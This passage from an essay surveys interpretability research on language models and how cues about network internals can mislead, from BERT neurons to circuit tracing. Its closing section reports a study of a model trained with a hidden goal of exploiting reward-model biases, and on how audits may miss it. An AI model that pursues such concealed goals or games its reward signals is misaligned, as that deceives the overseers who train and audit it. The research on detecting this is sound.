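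The researchers had found ten heads that respond when a user suggests an answer, and the stricter definition still helped them rule out the possibility that these were just induction heads copying the suggestion. None of the ten passed both thresholds, and none showed more copying than chance would produce.

These percentages measure how common one known type of head is, not what share of a network's parts have a counterpart in another network. To find that share, a researcher would have to look for a match for every neuron, feature or head, including the many that nobody can interpret. Similar activations would not be enough to establish a match. Olah and colleagues point out that a fur detector and a dog-body detector would often be active on the same photographs without being the same feature, so they wanted evidence that the weights connecting the features match as well.

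Even where a part clearly recurs, its importance can vary. *Reading Without a Reader* removed the head with the highest prefix-matching score from each model and measured how much worse the model became at completing repeated sequences. The damage was significant in OPT-125M and two sizes of Pythia, where it exceeded the damage from removing any of 24 random heads, but it was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. The GPT-2 models may have other heads with the same function, which removing one head at a time would not reveal. Removing the layer of ordinary neurons at the same depth did comparable or greater damage, so a near-perfect score doesn't mean that the head is the main contributor to completing repeated sequences.

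## Network cues that led to wrong conclusions, 2021 to 2026

Researchers measure induction heads on repeated random text because such text rules out other explanations. Many other network cues lack this kind of control. A researcher infers what the network computes from the sentences that activate a neuron most, or from a shape in the weights. Since 2021, several groups have rechecked such inferences and found some wrong and others hard to settle.

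### One neuron, three apparent meanings

A common way to interpret a neuron in a language model is to run many sentences through the model, take the ten that activate the neuron most, and look for something they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on BERT, a language model from 2018, with four collections of text. In three of them, neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to mean three different things:

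| Collection | Sentences that activated neuron 221 most | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | questions about the meaning of a song | song titles |
| Wikipedia passages | reports of events that open with a date | historical events |
| Novels | someone takes a document, a card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket | pulling out an object |

A researcher who had only the Quora questions could easily have called 221 a song neuron and moved on.

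To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for a pattern in each of 87 sets of ten sentences. Each set was the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction (a randomly weighted combination of all 768 neurons), or ten random sentences, and the annotators didn't know which.

| Sets of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
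|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

A visible pattern is no evidence that a particular neuron stands for a concept any more than a random direction does. Patterns were about as common for random directions as for neurons, which gives a diagnostic strength of about 1 (0.80 / 0.82). The neurons look meaningful when compared only with random sentences, because patterns turned up nearly six times as often for the neurons.

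Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the patterns mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It represents each one as 768 numbers, or a point in a space with 768 dimensions, and sentences on similar subjects lie close together. If a question about a song lies furthest out in some direction, its neighbours, also about songs, will be nearly as far out. The top ten will then be full of questions about songs even if the direction has nothing to do with music. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, so a different cluster lies furthest out in each.

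Some of the patterns were probably imaginary. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets. Unusual sentences also contributed. The most isolated 1% of Quora questions supplied 48% of the top activations in that collection, but the patterns persisted when the researchers left those questions out.

They leave open the possibility that BERT has meaningful directions. In another test, they divided each collection into fifths by a neuron's activation and counted words in each fifth. Within a single collection, a word became steadily more or less common from fifth to fifth in 23% to 30% of cases, compared with 1.7% by chance. This happened in all four collections in only 1.9% of cases, though chance alone would almost never produce that. They advise testing an interpretation on several datasets.

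*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a later study that also relied on top-activating texts, argues that the neurons it examines may not be subject to the illusion because each one promotes a particular next token, whatever the context, and because the texts come from a varied collection. It concedes that a neuron might still reach its highest activations in only one kind of text. The first reason seems better, since the token that a neuron promotes depends largely on its outgoing weights, not on which texts someone searches.

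### The Clock and the Pizza

In modular addition, researchers at least know what the network should compute. The correct output is (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1 because the numbers start again after 12.

A network that learns this task starts by giving each number an embedding, a list of values that training adjusts. After training, the embeddings often lie on a circle when researchers plot the two directions in which they vary most:

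Eₐ ≈ (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p

The whole number k sets the order of the numbers around the circle, and a network usually learns several circles with different values of k.

Anyone who can read a clock can see how to add numbers with such a circle, by turning each number into an angle, adding the angles, and reading off the answer. For 10 + 3, the angles are 300° and 90°, which add up to 390°, or 30°, the position of 1. Neel Nanda and colleagues described this method in one-layer transformers in 2023, and it later became known as the Clock. Besides finding the circle, they supported their account by removing parts of the network, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025). A researcher who finds a circle in the next network may be tempted to skip that step.

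Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks in which this shortcut leads to the wrong conclusion. They used p = 59 and compared a normal one-layer transformer with one whose attention was fixed to treat both numbers alike. Both usually learned circles. But the Clock has to multiply values from one number by values from the other, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and only normal attention can do this multiplication.

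The network with fixed attention averages the two embeddings instead, which gives the point halfway between them:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The 12-hour clock shows why this helps:

| Sum | Clock: added angle | Pizza: direction of midpoint | Pizza: distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 = 1 | 30° | 195° | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 30° | 15° | 0.26 |
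| 1 + 7 = 8 | 240° | none | 0 |

The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on one line through the centre, at 15° on one side and 195° on the other. The lines for the different answers divide the disc into slices, hence the name Pizza. To get from the line to the answer, the network has to double the angle, which turns both 15° and 195° into 30°. It can do this approximately with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and simple neurons can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

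For each possible answer c, the two methods give these logits:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The Clock and Pizza algorithms both give the right answer the highest score, so the network's answers alone may not show which one it uses. But Pizza's scores include an extra factor that shrinks as the two numbers being added approach opposite sides of the circle. For 0 + 1, Pizza scores the right answer 0.13 above the next one. For 10 + 3, the gap is only 0.03, and for 1 + 7 there is no gap.

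Zhong and colleagues tested for this difference. In the network with fixed attention, the logits depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers, and small changes to either embedding had almost the same effect (99% similarity, compared with 33% in the normal network). They then kept one circle at a time and compared the fixed-attention network's logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%. Someone who had tried only the Clock formula might have accepted it and attributed the remaining 25% to noise.

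A network can also contain a circle that contributes very little to its answers. In the same network, the three main circles could reach 99.7% accuracy without the others, while three more reached only 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra circles formed early in training to help with opposite pairs, and that the network later relied on them less.

Many networks solved the task without circular embeddings. Of the one-layer transformers that got every validation sum right, only 34.31% met Zhong and colleagues' test for circularity, and for networks with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others had embeddings along a line or a three-dimensional curve, which the researchers did not explain. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes circular structure as a "robust empirical regularity" in studies of modular addition, citing Zhong and colleagues'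 study among its evidence. The disagreement may come partly from definitions, because Zhong and colleagues used a strict test and deliberately varied attention and width.

### Are they really two algorithms?

Two papers from 2025, by largely the same group, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different. McCracken and colleagues argue that both are versions of one abstract method, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10, because each remainder rules out some of the possibilities. In the networks, a group of neurons with the same frequency narrows the answer to a set of likely candidates, and groups with other frequencies narrow it further. On their view, the difference between Clock and Pizza is like the difference between two programs that run the same search with different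 data structures.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and say that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They downloaded trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the summed inputs to neurons of one frequency, before negative values are set to zero. These sums formed a disc in the supposed Clock network, as in the Pizza network. They also trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. On their measure of distance, networks with normal and fixed attention differed by 0.02 to 0.03, while both differed by 0.17 to 0.21 from a design that initially keeps the two numbers separate.

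They support this with a theorem, which assumes that each neuron receives one wave for a plus another for b:

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

If the starting points of the waves, φ₁ and φ₂, are always equal, the neurons together form the Pizza's disc. If φ₁ and φ₂ vary independently, the neurons form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Neither case can produce the Clock's circle, largely because the argument assumes that each neuron is a plain sum of two waves, which leaves out the multiplication that the Clock needs. The argument therefore depends on how well real neurons fit this formula. Most seem to fit it well, but the paper's appendix reports that some neurons in networks with normal attention also contain a term that depends directly on a + b.

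The two kinds of network also remain distinguishable on one of Zhong and colleagues' own measures, which compares how similar the effects of changing each embedding are. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues label that difference "very strong" in their table but call it small in their text. The networks probably have more in common than the names Clock and Pizza suggest, but the evidence doesn't show that they are identical. Whether they count as one algorithm depends on the purpose of the description. For example, a researcher who wants to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong needs to know how much the network depends on the distance between the numbers.

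Something similar happened with permutations, the ways of reordering a list. According to McCracken and colleagues, one group extended the Clock idea to networks that combine permutations, but another group studied networks trained under identical conditions and found a different method, based on dividing the permutations into sets.

### Periodic weights in networks that cannot add

A network can have the right periodic structure and still fail at addition. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained on data with so many wrong answers that they never learned to handle new sums. Their weights still formed waves, and the starting points of these waves largely kept the relation that correct addition requires, in which the starting point for the answer equals the sum of those for a and b. Idealised networks built from these extracted values reached 95.8%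 accuracy, compared with 0.40% for the original networks.

The paper concludes that the algorithm was already there and that further training sharpens it. That may be right, but the researchers built the idealised networks knowing what a good solution looks like, so some of the 95.8% may come from that knowledge. Either way, someone who saw the waves and inferred that the original network could add would have found its answers wrong almost every time they checked.

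*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that in networks that do add, experiments that remove or isolate the periodic components give strong evidence that these components matter. The experiments don't show how a network uses the components, since the Clock and Pizza algorithms both need them.

### Brackets without a stack

The circles were visible in the embeddings. Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, examined a cue in attention, using networks trained on correctly nested brackets of several types. Programmers usually handle such brackets with a stack, a list where the last item in is the first out. Each opening bracket goes on top, and a closing bracket must match the top one and removes it. Take this unfinished text:

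```
( [ ] {
```

When `{` is on top of a stack of unclosed brackets, the next closing bracket has to be `}`. If an attention head always attends to the most recent unclosed bracket, a researcher will naturally infer that the network has learned to use a stack.

Yet a head that spreads its attention evenly can do the job too. In an invented example, an earlier layer has marked the depth of each bracket, and the head gives a quarter of its attention to each of the four. Opening brackets contribute a positive value and closing brackets the same value with a minus sign:

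¼ (round₁ + square₂ − square₂ + curly₂) = ¼ (round₁ + curly₂)

The square brackets cancel out because the head gives equal attention to both brackets of a closed pair. If the attention were unequal, some of the pair's value would remain. The deepest bracket left is the curly one, which again gives `}`.

Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with a simple first layer can predict brackets optimally at any length if and only if its attention meets a balance condition. Many attention patterns meet it, including some that look nothing like a stack. Typical patterns in the networks they trained didn't exactly match a stack either. A researcher who searched for stack-like attention would therefore have missed networks that could process brackets, much as someone who looks for a swap as a sign of sorting will miss a call to `sort`.

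Wen and colleagues criticise what they call myopic methods, which examine one component at a time. They acknowledge that training may favour some solutions over others, so an attention pattern could still be informative in practice. Their theorems cover a small, artificial language and don't show how often attention patterns mislead researchers in ordinary language models. The theorems do have a practical use, since networks handled longer texts better when Wen and colleagues pushed them towards balanced attention during training.

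### Interpretable features in random networks

The sparse autoencoders that Gorton used on an image classifier are now common in work on language models, where one autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features. That is too many for people to read, so researchers often have a language model write an explanation of each. To score an explanation, they can give the model texts with certain tokens marked and ask it to judge from the explanation which texts have the right tokens marked. A high score suggests that people can put the feature's meaning into words, but it doesn't by itself show that the network learned the feature and computes with it.

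Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this inference on networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers, and trained autoencoders on the models' activations. They also used untrained copies of the models. In many cases, especially in the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well on automated interpretability metrics as features from the trained ones.

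The examples help explain why. One feature from an untrained network responded to "papers" and another to "trainers". A token has the same embedding wherever it appears, and even random weights can carry that information from layer to layer, so an autoencoder can find a direction for that token. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, scores fell to around chance. They haven't settled whether random networks only preserve structure already in language or also add to it.

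The explanations could be quite wrong about the examples. One feature from a randomised network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model explained the feature as responding to nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something. A researcher who read only the explanation might have thought that a network with random weights had a concept of ownership.

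Another measure did separate the networks. Heap and colleagues recorded how a feature's activation was spread over different tokens and calculated the entropy:

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the activation that falls on token t. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features there were more abstract. In random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise. Only the trained networks had features with both high entropy and a high explanation score. The combination is better evidence than the score alone, just as a swap that depends on a comparison is better evidence than a swap alone.

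Heap and colleagues object to using average scores as proof and recommend random networks as a routine comparison, but they say they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing of value in trained networks. Their experiments cover one family of models. They also cite earlier studies in which trained and random networks were easier to tell apart, one with one-layer transformers and one with chess games. They suggest that language may differ from chess because any particular concept is rare in text, whereas a useful chess idea, such as a knight fork, is not necessarily rare.

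### Several explanations for one network

A researcher who finds one good explanation of a large model can't search for all the others. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. The networks learned Boolean functions, which take true-or-false inputs and give a true-or-false answer.

An invented example shows how one network can have two readings. It computes "exactly one of x and y is true", with 1 for true and 0 for false:

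| x | y | h₁ = x + y | h₂ = max(0, x + y − 1) | Output = h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One researcher could say that h₁ counts the true inputs and that the network subtracts two when both are true. Another could say that h₁ detects "at least one", h₂ detects "both", and the network answers yes when the first holds and the second does not. Both readings fit every row, but in this case an intervention can distinguish them. If a researcher changes h₁ from 2 to 1 while both inputs are true, the output becomes −1, as expected if h₁ is a count. Under the other reading, the answer should not change, because "at least one" is still true.

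Méloux and colleagues found that such ambiguity is common and that interventions do not always remove it. Different circuits in the same network could reproduce its behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. They also started from candidate algorithms and tested whether the network's internal values changed as each one predicted. Several algorithms passed, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the network's activations.

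Two explanations can both be correct if they describe the same computation in different words or at different levels of detail, as McCracken and colleagues say of the Clock and the Pizza. They become a problem when they conflict on a case that matters. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to meet several complementary criteria, which would at least reduce the number of candidates. The networks they studied are tiny, and it isn't clear whether a larger network with a harder task would allow more explanations or fewer.

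### Four kinds of failure, and the missing base rates

These mistakes have close parallels in code:

| Why the cue misled | In a network | In code |
|---|---|---|
| It also occurs without the function | waves with the right starting points in networks that can't add | a swap in nested loops that only reverse a list |
| It fits several mechanisms | circles in both Clock and Pizza networks | starting values that MD5 and SHA-1 share |
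| Someone selected the examples | the top ten sentences from one collection | the test input 2, 5, 9, which a descending sort and a reversal treat alike |
| A tool produced it | the explanation of the "Stark" feature | names that DIRTY attached to the wrong inputs |

Some cases belong in more than one row. Single-token features in random networks occur without any learned function, but the autoencoder also helps produce them, because it is trained to describe any activations with a few directions at a time. The bracket and Boolean function cases belong mainly in the second row.

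Diagnostic strength measures the first kind of failure, but calculating it requires knowing how often the cue appears without the function. Researchers could count this in programs with known purposes, but not in large networks, because they would first have to work out what thousands of parts do, which is what they want the cues for. Zhong and colleagues could count circles only among networks they already knew could add, so their 34.31% is the rate of the cue when the function is present. That rate makes a missing circle weak evidence that a network can't add, but it doesn't measure how strongly a circle indicates that a network can.

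Random directions and random networks can substitute for the missing rate, but they may make a cue look more reliable than it is. A trained network contains many parts that have learned to do something else, and these may resemble the part a researcher is looking for much more closely than random weights do. For example, many of Yin and Steinhardt's function-vector heads had fairly high induction scores.

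Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cue appears in 90% of the parts with a certain function, 1% of random parts, and 45% of the other parts of a trained network. Its diagnostic strength is 90 against random parts but only 2 against the other trained parts. If one in 50 parts of the trained network has the function, the odds before seeing the cue are 1:49. A researcher who sees the cue and relies on the random comparison will multiply those odds by 90 and be about 65% confident that the part has the function. Multiplying by 2 instead gives the correct figure, about 4%.

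## Testing what a cue suggests, 2022 to 2026

A researcher can test what a cue suggests about a particular network without knowing how often the cue misleads. Reverse engineers test their guesses about programs with a debugger. Networks are in one way easier to experiment on, because a researcher can record or change any internal value. Stating a hypothesis precisely enough for an experiment to refute it is harder than running the experiment, and Brooks's reader has the same problem with a first guess.

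### Values that should be interchangeable

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a general way to test a hypothesis about a network. If part of the network depends on only one property of the input, its value on one input should work just as well on any other input where that property is the same. The researcher swaps such values and measures how much worse the network performs.

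Take a network that reads three whole numbers from 0 to 9 and answers yes if the first or the second is above 3. (The example expands on one of Redwood Research's.) A researcher has a hypothesis about four of its parts, and wants to know which swaps it allows when the input is 5, 6, 7:

| Part | Hypothesis | A swap that should do no harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | checks whether the first number is above 3 | A's value on 8, 0, 4 |
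| B | checks whether the second number is above 3 | B's value on 1, 9, 2 |
| C | doesn't matter | C's value on any input |
| D | combines A and B | D's value on 0, 5, 1 |

The full method works back from the output, makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, all at once, and repeats this for many random inputs.

Suppose the researcher wrongly thinks that A checks whether the first number is above 5. A's values for 0 to 5 would then be interchangeable, but they aren't, because the real threshold is 3. On the input 5, 2, 7, the right answer is yes, but replacing A's value with the one from the input 1, 0, 4 changes the network's answer to no. If all numbers are equally likely, swapping A alone in this way lowers the network's accuracy from 100% to 89.3%.

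That sounds like a small loss, but most of the right answers are yes, so the network would score 73.1% even if someone shuffled the right answers among the inputs. Redwood Research therefore counts performance with shuffled answers as 0% and normal performance as 100%. (They measure prediction error, but accuracy is simpler here.)

performance recovered = (0.893 − 0.731) / (1 − 0.731) ≈ 0.60

Matching A, B and D to steps in the hypothesis resembles Brooks's binding, but causal scrubbing treats the unmatched parts differently. Leaving C out is a claim that C carries no relevant information, and the swaps test that claim along with the rest of the hypothesis.

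Many researchers test whether a part of a network matters by setting its value to zero. Redwood Research objects that this can break the network even when the part carries no information about the input. For example, if a part's value is always close to 10 and later parts depend on that, setting it to zero will do damage. Replacing it with the part's value on another input keeps it in its usual range.

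The researchers tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of round brackets as balanced or unbalanced. They thought two attention heads checked for an opening bracket at the start and equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while a third head checked that no bracket closed before it had opened. They then added claims about where these heads got their information. The hypothesis recovered 88% of performance with the claims about the first two heads, 84% with the claims about the third head, and 72% with both sets.

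The most detailed hypothesis has the lowest score because it permits the most swaps. The hypothesis that everything in the network matters permits no swaps, so it can't fail. A score therefore means little unless we also know how many swaps the hypothesis permits.

They also tested the usual account of induction heads, in which the head matches a single token, in a two-layer model on web text where repeating an earlier pattern would often help. This account recovered only 35% of performance. Letting the head compare three tokens in a row and receive more information from the first layer raised the score to 86%. So the usual account describes well what an induction head does with repeated random tokens, but it leaves out much of how this model used its heads on ordinary text.

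A hypothesis can also pass the test for the wrong reason. If the first numbers in the data were only 1, 3, 6 and 8, "above 3" and "even" would permit exactly the same swaps, and only different data could distinguish them. This is another way for several explanations to fit one network.

A few months later, one of the researchers admitted in a comment on the post to being unsure what the percentages meant. A score of 50% could come from an explanation that is mostly right but omits minor details, or from one that is basically wrong. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the post, later said that the results had helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. He thought nobody had yet produced a very faithful explanation of anything larger than a toy model, and recommended judging methods by whether they help with practical tasks. Another researcher replied that they had tested the published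 explanation of modular addition with causal scrubbing, and that it held up quite well.

### Labels written by a language model

Causal scrubbing needs a hypothesis to start with. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the hypotheses. They gave the model texts with a neuron's activation on each token and asked for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). They did this for all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2.

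Such a label for a neuron is a guess made after the fact, like the names that DIRTY adds to decompiled code. Researchers can compare DIRTY's guesses with the names a programmer chose, but a neuron has no original name to compare with its label.

To score a label, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from the label, then correlated the predictions with the real activations. More than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI wrote in its summary of the work that the vast majority scored poorly, that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4.

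Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, took 300 of the labels with scores of 0.8 or more and tested them in both directions:

| Measure | What it measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | how often the neuron is active on words that fit the label | 64% |
| Recall | how often words that activate the neuron fit the label | 50% |

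For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

Labels with such errors can score well because the score uses only ten texts, five that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The score would expose the mistake only if one of the random texts contained "2001". If one text in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Huang and colleagues instead generate test words from the label, so about half of their examples would contain "2001".

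Their test is rather harsh in that it counts a neuron as active whenever its activation is above zero, while OpenAI claims only that a high-scoring label accounts for most of the neuron's strong activations. Some of the failures in recall may come from weak activations, which were also hard to interpret in the curve detectors.

A neuron can respond to years without the network using it to calculate with years. To test for use, Huang and colleagues swapped activations between prompts. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should continue with 2024. The researchers can then replace one neuron's activation with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If the network takes the year from that neuron, its answer should change to 2001. In causal scrubbing, by contrast, the permitted swaps should leave the network's performance unchanged. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues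 (2025) develop a general theory for explanations of this kind.

Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted. They also swapped groups of neurons that GPT-4's labels associated with numbers, verbs, times or places. On most tasks these groups did no better than random ones. The group for numbers did better than random, but much worse than neurons the researchers chose by measuring which ones responded to the relevant words.

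The results for groups of neurons are stronger evidence against the labels than the single-neuron failures. A network can spread a concept over hundreds of neurons, so a test on one neuron can fail even if its label is right. But some neurons in the same layers did carry the information, and the labels were a poor guide to which ones.

Vague wording in the labels also causes problems. The label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language than in English.

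### From a graph to an intervention

Researchers at Anthropic tried to explain how features work together to produce an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then the company's lightweight commercial model.

They first trained a replacement for the model's layers of ordinary neurons, with up to 30 million features, of which only a few hundred are active on a typical token. For each prompt, they also copied the attention shares from the original model and added a correction for the replacement's errors. The combination gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

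An attribution graph shows how the active features contribute to one another and to the answer. The strength of each connection is a simple product:

contribution of feature s to feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

If a feature for Texas has an activation of 3 and its weight to a feature that promotes "Austin" is 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to that feature. A full graph can have millions of connections, so a program removes those with little influence. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started with machine-written labels but generally found labels written by people more reliable.

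One of their examples is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it could first identify the state and then its capital. The graph suggests the second route (the drawing is simplified):

```
Dallas  --> Texas ---------+
                           +--> say Austin --> "Austin"
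capital --> say a capital -+
```

The graph describes the replacement, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. They turned groups of features down or swapped them for others:

| Intervention | If the graph is right | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turn down "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" does not | as expected; the model names other state capitals |
| Turn down "say a capital" | the answer is no longer a capital | as expected |
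| Replace "Texas" with features for California | the answer is California's capital | "Sacramento" |

The California result is the most convincing, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain the answer "Sacramento". However, the graph also contains a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses a shortcut alongside the two steps, so both explanations are partly correct.

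The researchers fixed their labels and groups before they measured the results, which left them less room to reinterpret the evidence to fit a favourite hypothesis, as Brooks expected programmers to do. But Ameisen and colleagues still had some freedom, because they usually tried an intervention at several layers and reported the layer with the largest effect. The way the interventions work also guarantees some agreement between graph and experiment, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

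Turning a feature down here means setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value. This takes the model outside its usual range, so Redwood Research's objection to zeros also applies. A surprising answer could come from damage to the model, though damage is unlikely to explain "Sacramento".

### Starting without a hypothesis

Lindsey and colleagues argue for looking at the network before deciding what it does. They think the right hypothesis will often be harder to come up with than to test, because training can produce mechanisms nobody anticipated. Their approach is nearly the reverse of Brooks's theory, in which the first guess comes from knowledge of the task, and is closer to what O'Brien and colleagues called inference-based comprehension.

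A rhyming couplet gives their argument some support. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to choose the last word only on reaching it. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". A researcher who looked for signs of improvisation only at the last word might have missed the features at the line break. But the researchers found such planning features in only about half of the poems they studied, so the model may not always plan ahead, or the method may miss some of the planning.

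Reading a graph also involves something like beacons. Lindsey and colleagues report that "to a trained eye" the key mechanisms can stand out within ten minutes, and that the overall picture is usually clear in an hour or two. Testing can take longer.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they get satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they try. Their published examples come from these successes, and even in those cases the explanations cover only a small part of what the model does.

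Ameisen and colleagues measured how closely the replacement and the graphs follow the original:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the replacement, without corrections, predict the same next token? | 50% of the time |
| Does one feature's influence on another in the graph match the effect of removing it from the model? | rank correlation of 0.72 |

The first figure comes from an 18-layer model, on prompts that it completed correctly but without high confidence. The graphs also predicted the effects of a change much better a few layers after it than many layers after it.

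Because the method copies the attention shares, it can't explain why a head attends to a particular word. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model should continue with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the answer, but not that the model found it by matching the second "Aunt" to the first, which is the crucial step in how induction heads work.

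The corrections are another gap, because the graph shows them as sources of influence but doesn't explain them. When a request to write malware used scrambled spelling, corrections made up almost everything on the scrambled words, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. By default, a graph also shows only active features, so if the model answers a question because something has switched off its "can't answer" features, those features won't appear.

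Features can also be too narrow for the question. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that the model completed with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. This is one reason they group features by hand. The grouping is then part of the interpretation, so it needs testing too.

### Mistakes in human labels

Ameisen and colleagues could check labels thoroughly for addition, because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, they found that one set of features computed the approximate size of the answer and another computed its last digit, which together gave 95.

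Even so, Ameisen and colleagues had made many mistakes when labelling the features from ordinary texts. They had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", when it detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but they differ on 27 + 58, which also ends in 5. The complete set of sums includes cases like the second, which a handful of texts may lack. They expect the problem to be worse for subjects like refusals, where no complete list of cases exists.

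When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for individual digits, the features for the size of the answer stayed mostly intact. This supports the claim that one set of features handles the last digit and another the size. The researchers warn against reading much into the model's exact answers, though. After they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. The same reasoning predicts 92 after suppressing the 9, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91.

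### A model with a hidden goal

Researchers may be able to audit a model for goals it conceals if they can find mechanisms that its answers don't reveal. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that had been trained to have such a goal. The goal was to exploit known biases in reward models, which are models that developers often use to score another model's answers during training. One of these biases was a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes.

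The model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup. Features for reward-model biases were active, but they were active in every conversation with the model, whatever its subject. Their activity therefore isn't enough to show that they produced this answer, and it can't distinguish answers that serve the hidden goal from those that don't.

The graph showed only a weak path from the bias features to "Chocolate". Stronger paths came from features for recipes in general, including some for herbs, which suggests that training had also given the model a direct habit of recommending chocolate. When the researchers turned the bias features down, the answer changed to "vegetables". This shows that the bias features affected the answer in this case, but not that they were the main cause.

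Lindsey and colleagues knew about the goal and the chocolate bias from the start. Their case study therefore shows how they could trace a known problem, but it gives much less evidence about whether they could discover an unknown one. An audit is a fairer test of discovery if the investigators don't know what the model was trained to do.

They warn that their method would quite probably miss important computations in a dangerous model. A failed search is weak reassurance if the method often misses things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal and that an audit detects such goals a quarter of the time, without false alarms. If the audit finds nothing, the probability becomes:

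(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.077

The risk has fallen only from 10% to about 8%.

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced software for making attribution graphs of popular open-weight models. This lets other researchers use the method on models and prompts they choose, including prompts on which it fails.

### Better tests for labels, 2026

In 2026, researchers were still scoring labels by how well they predict activations, though some no longer judged a feature only by its strongest examples. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a Gemini model described each feature from documents with high, low and no activation. To test the description, the model then had to sort 50 documents into those bands.

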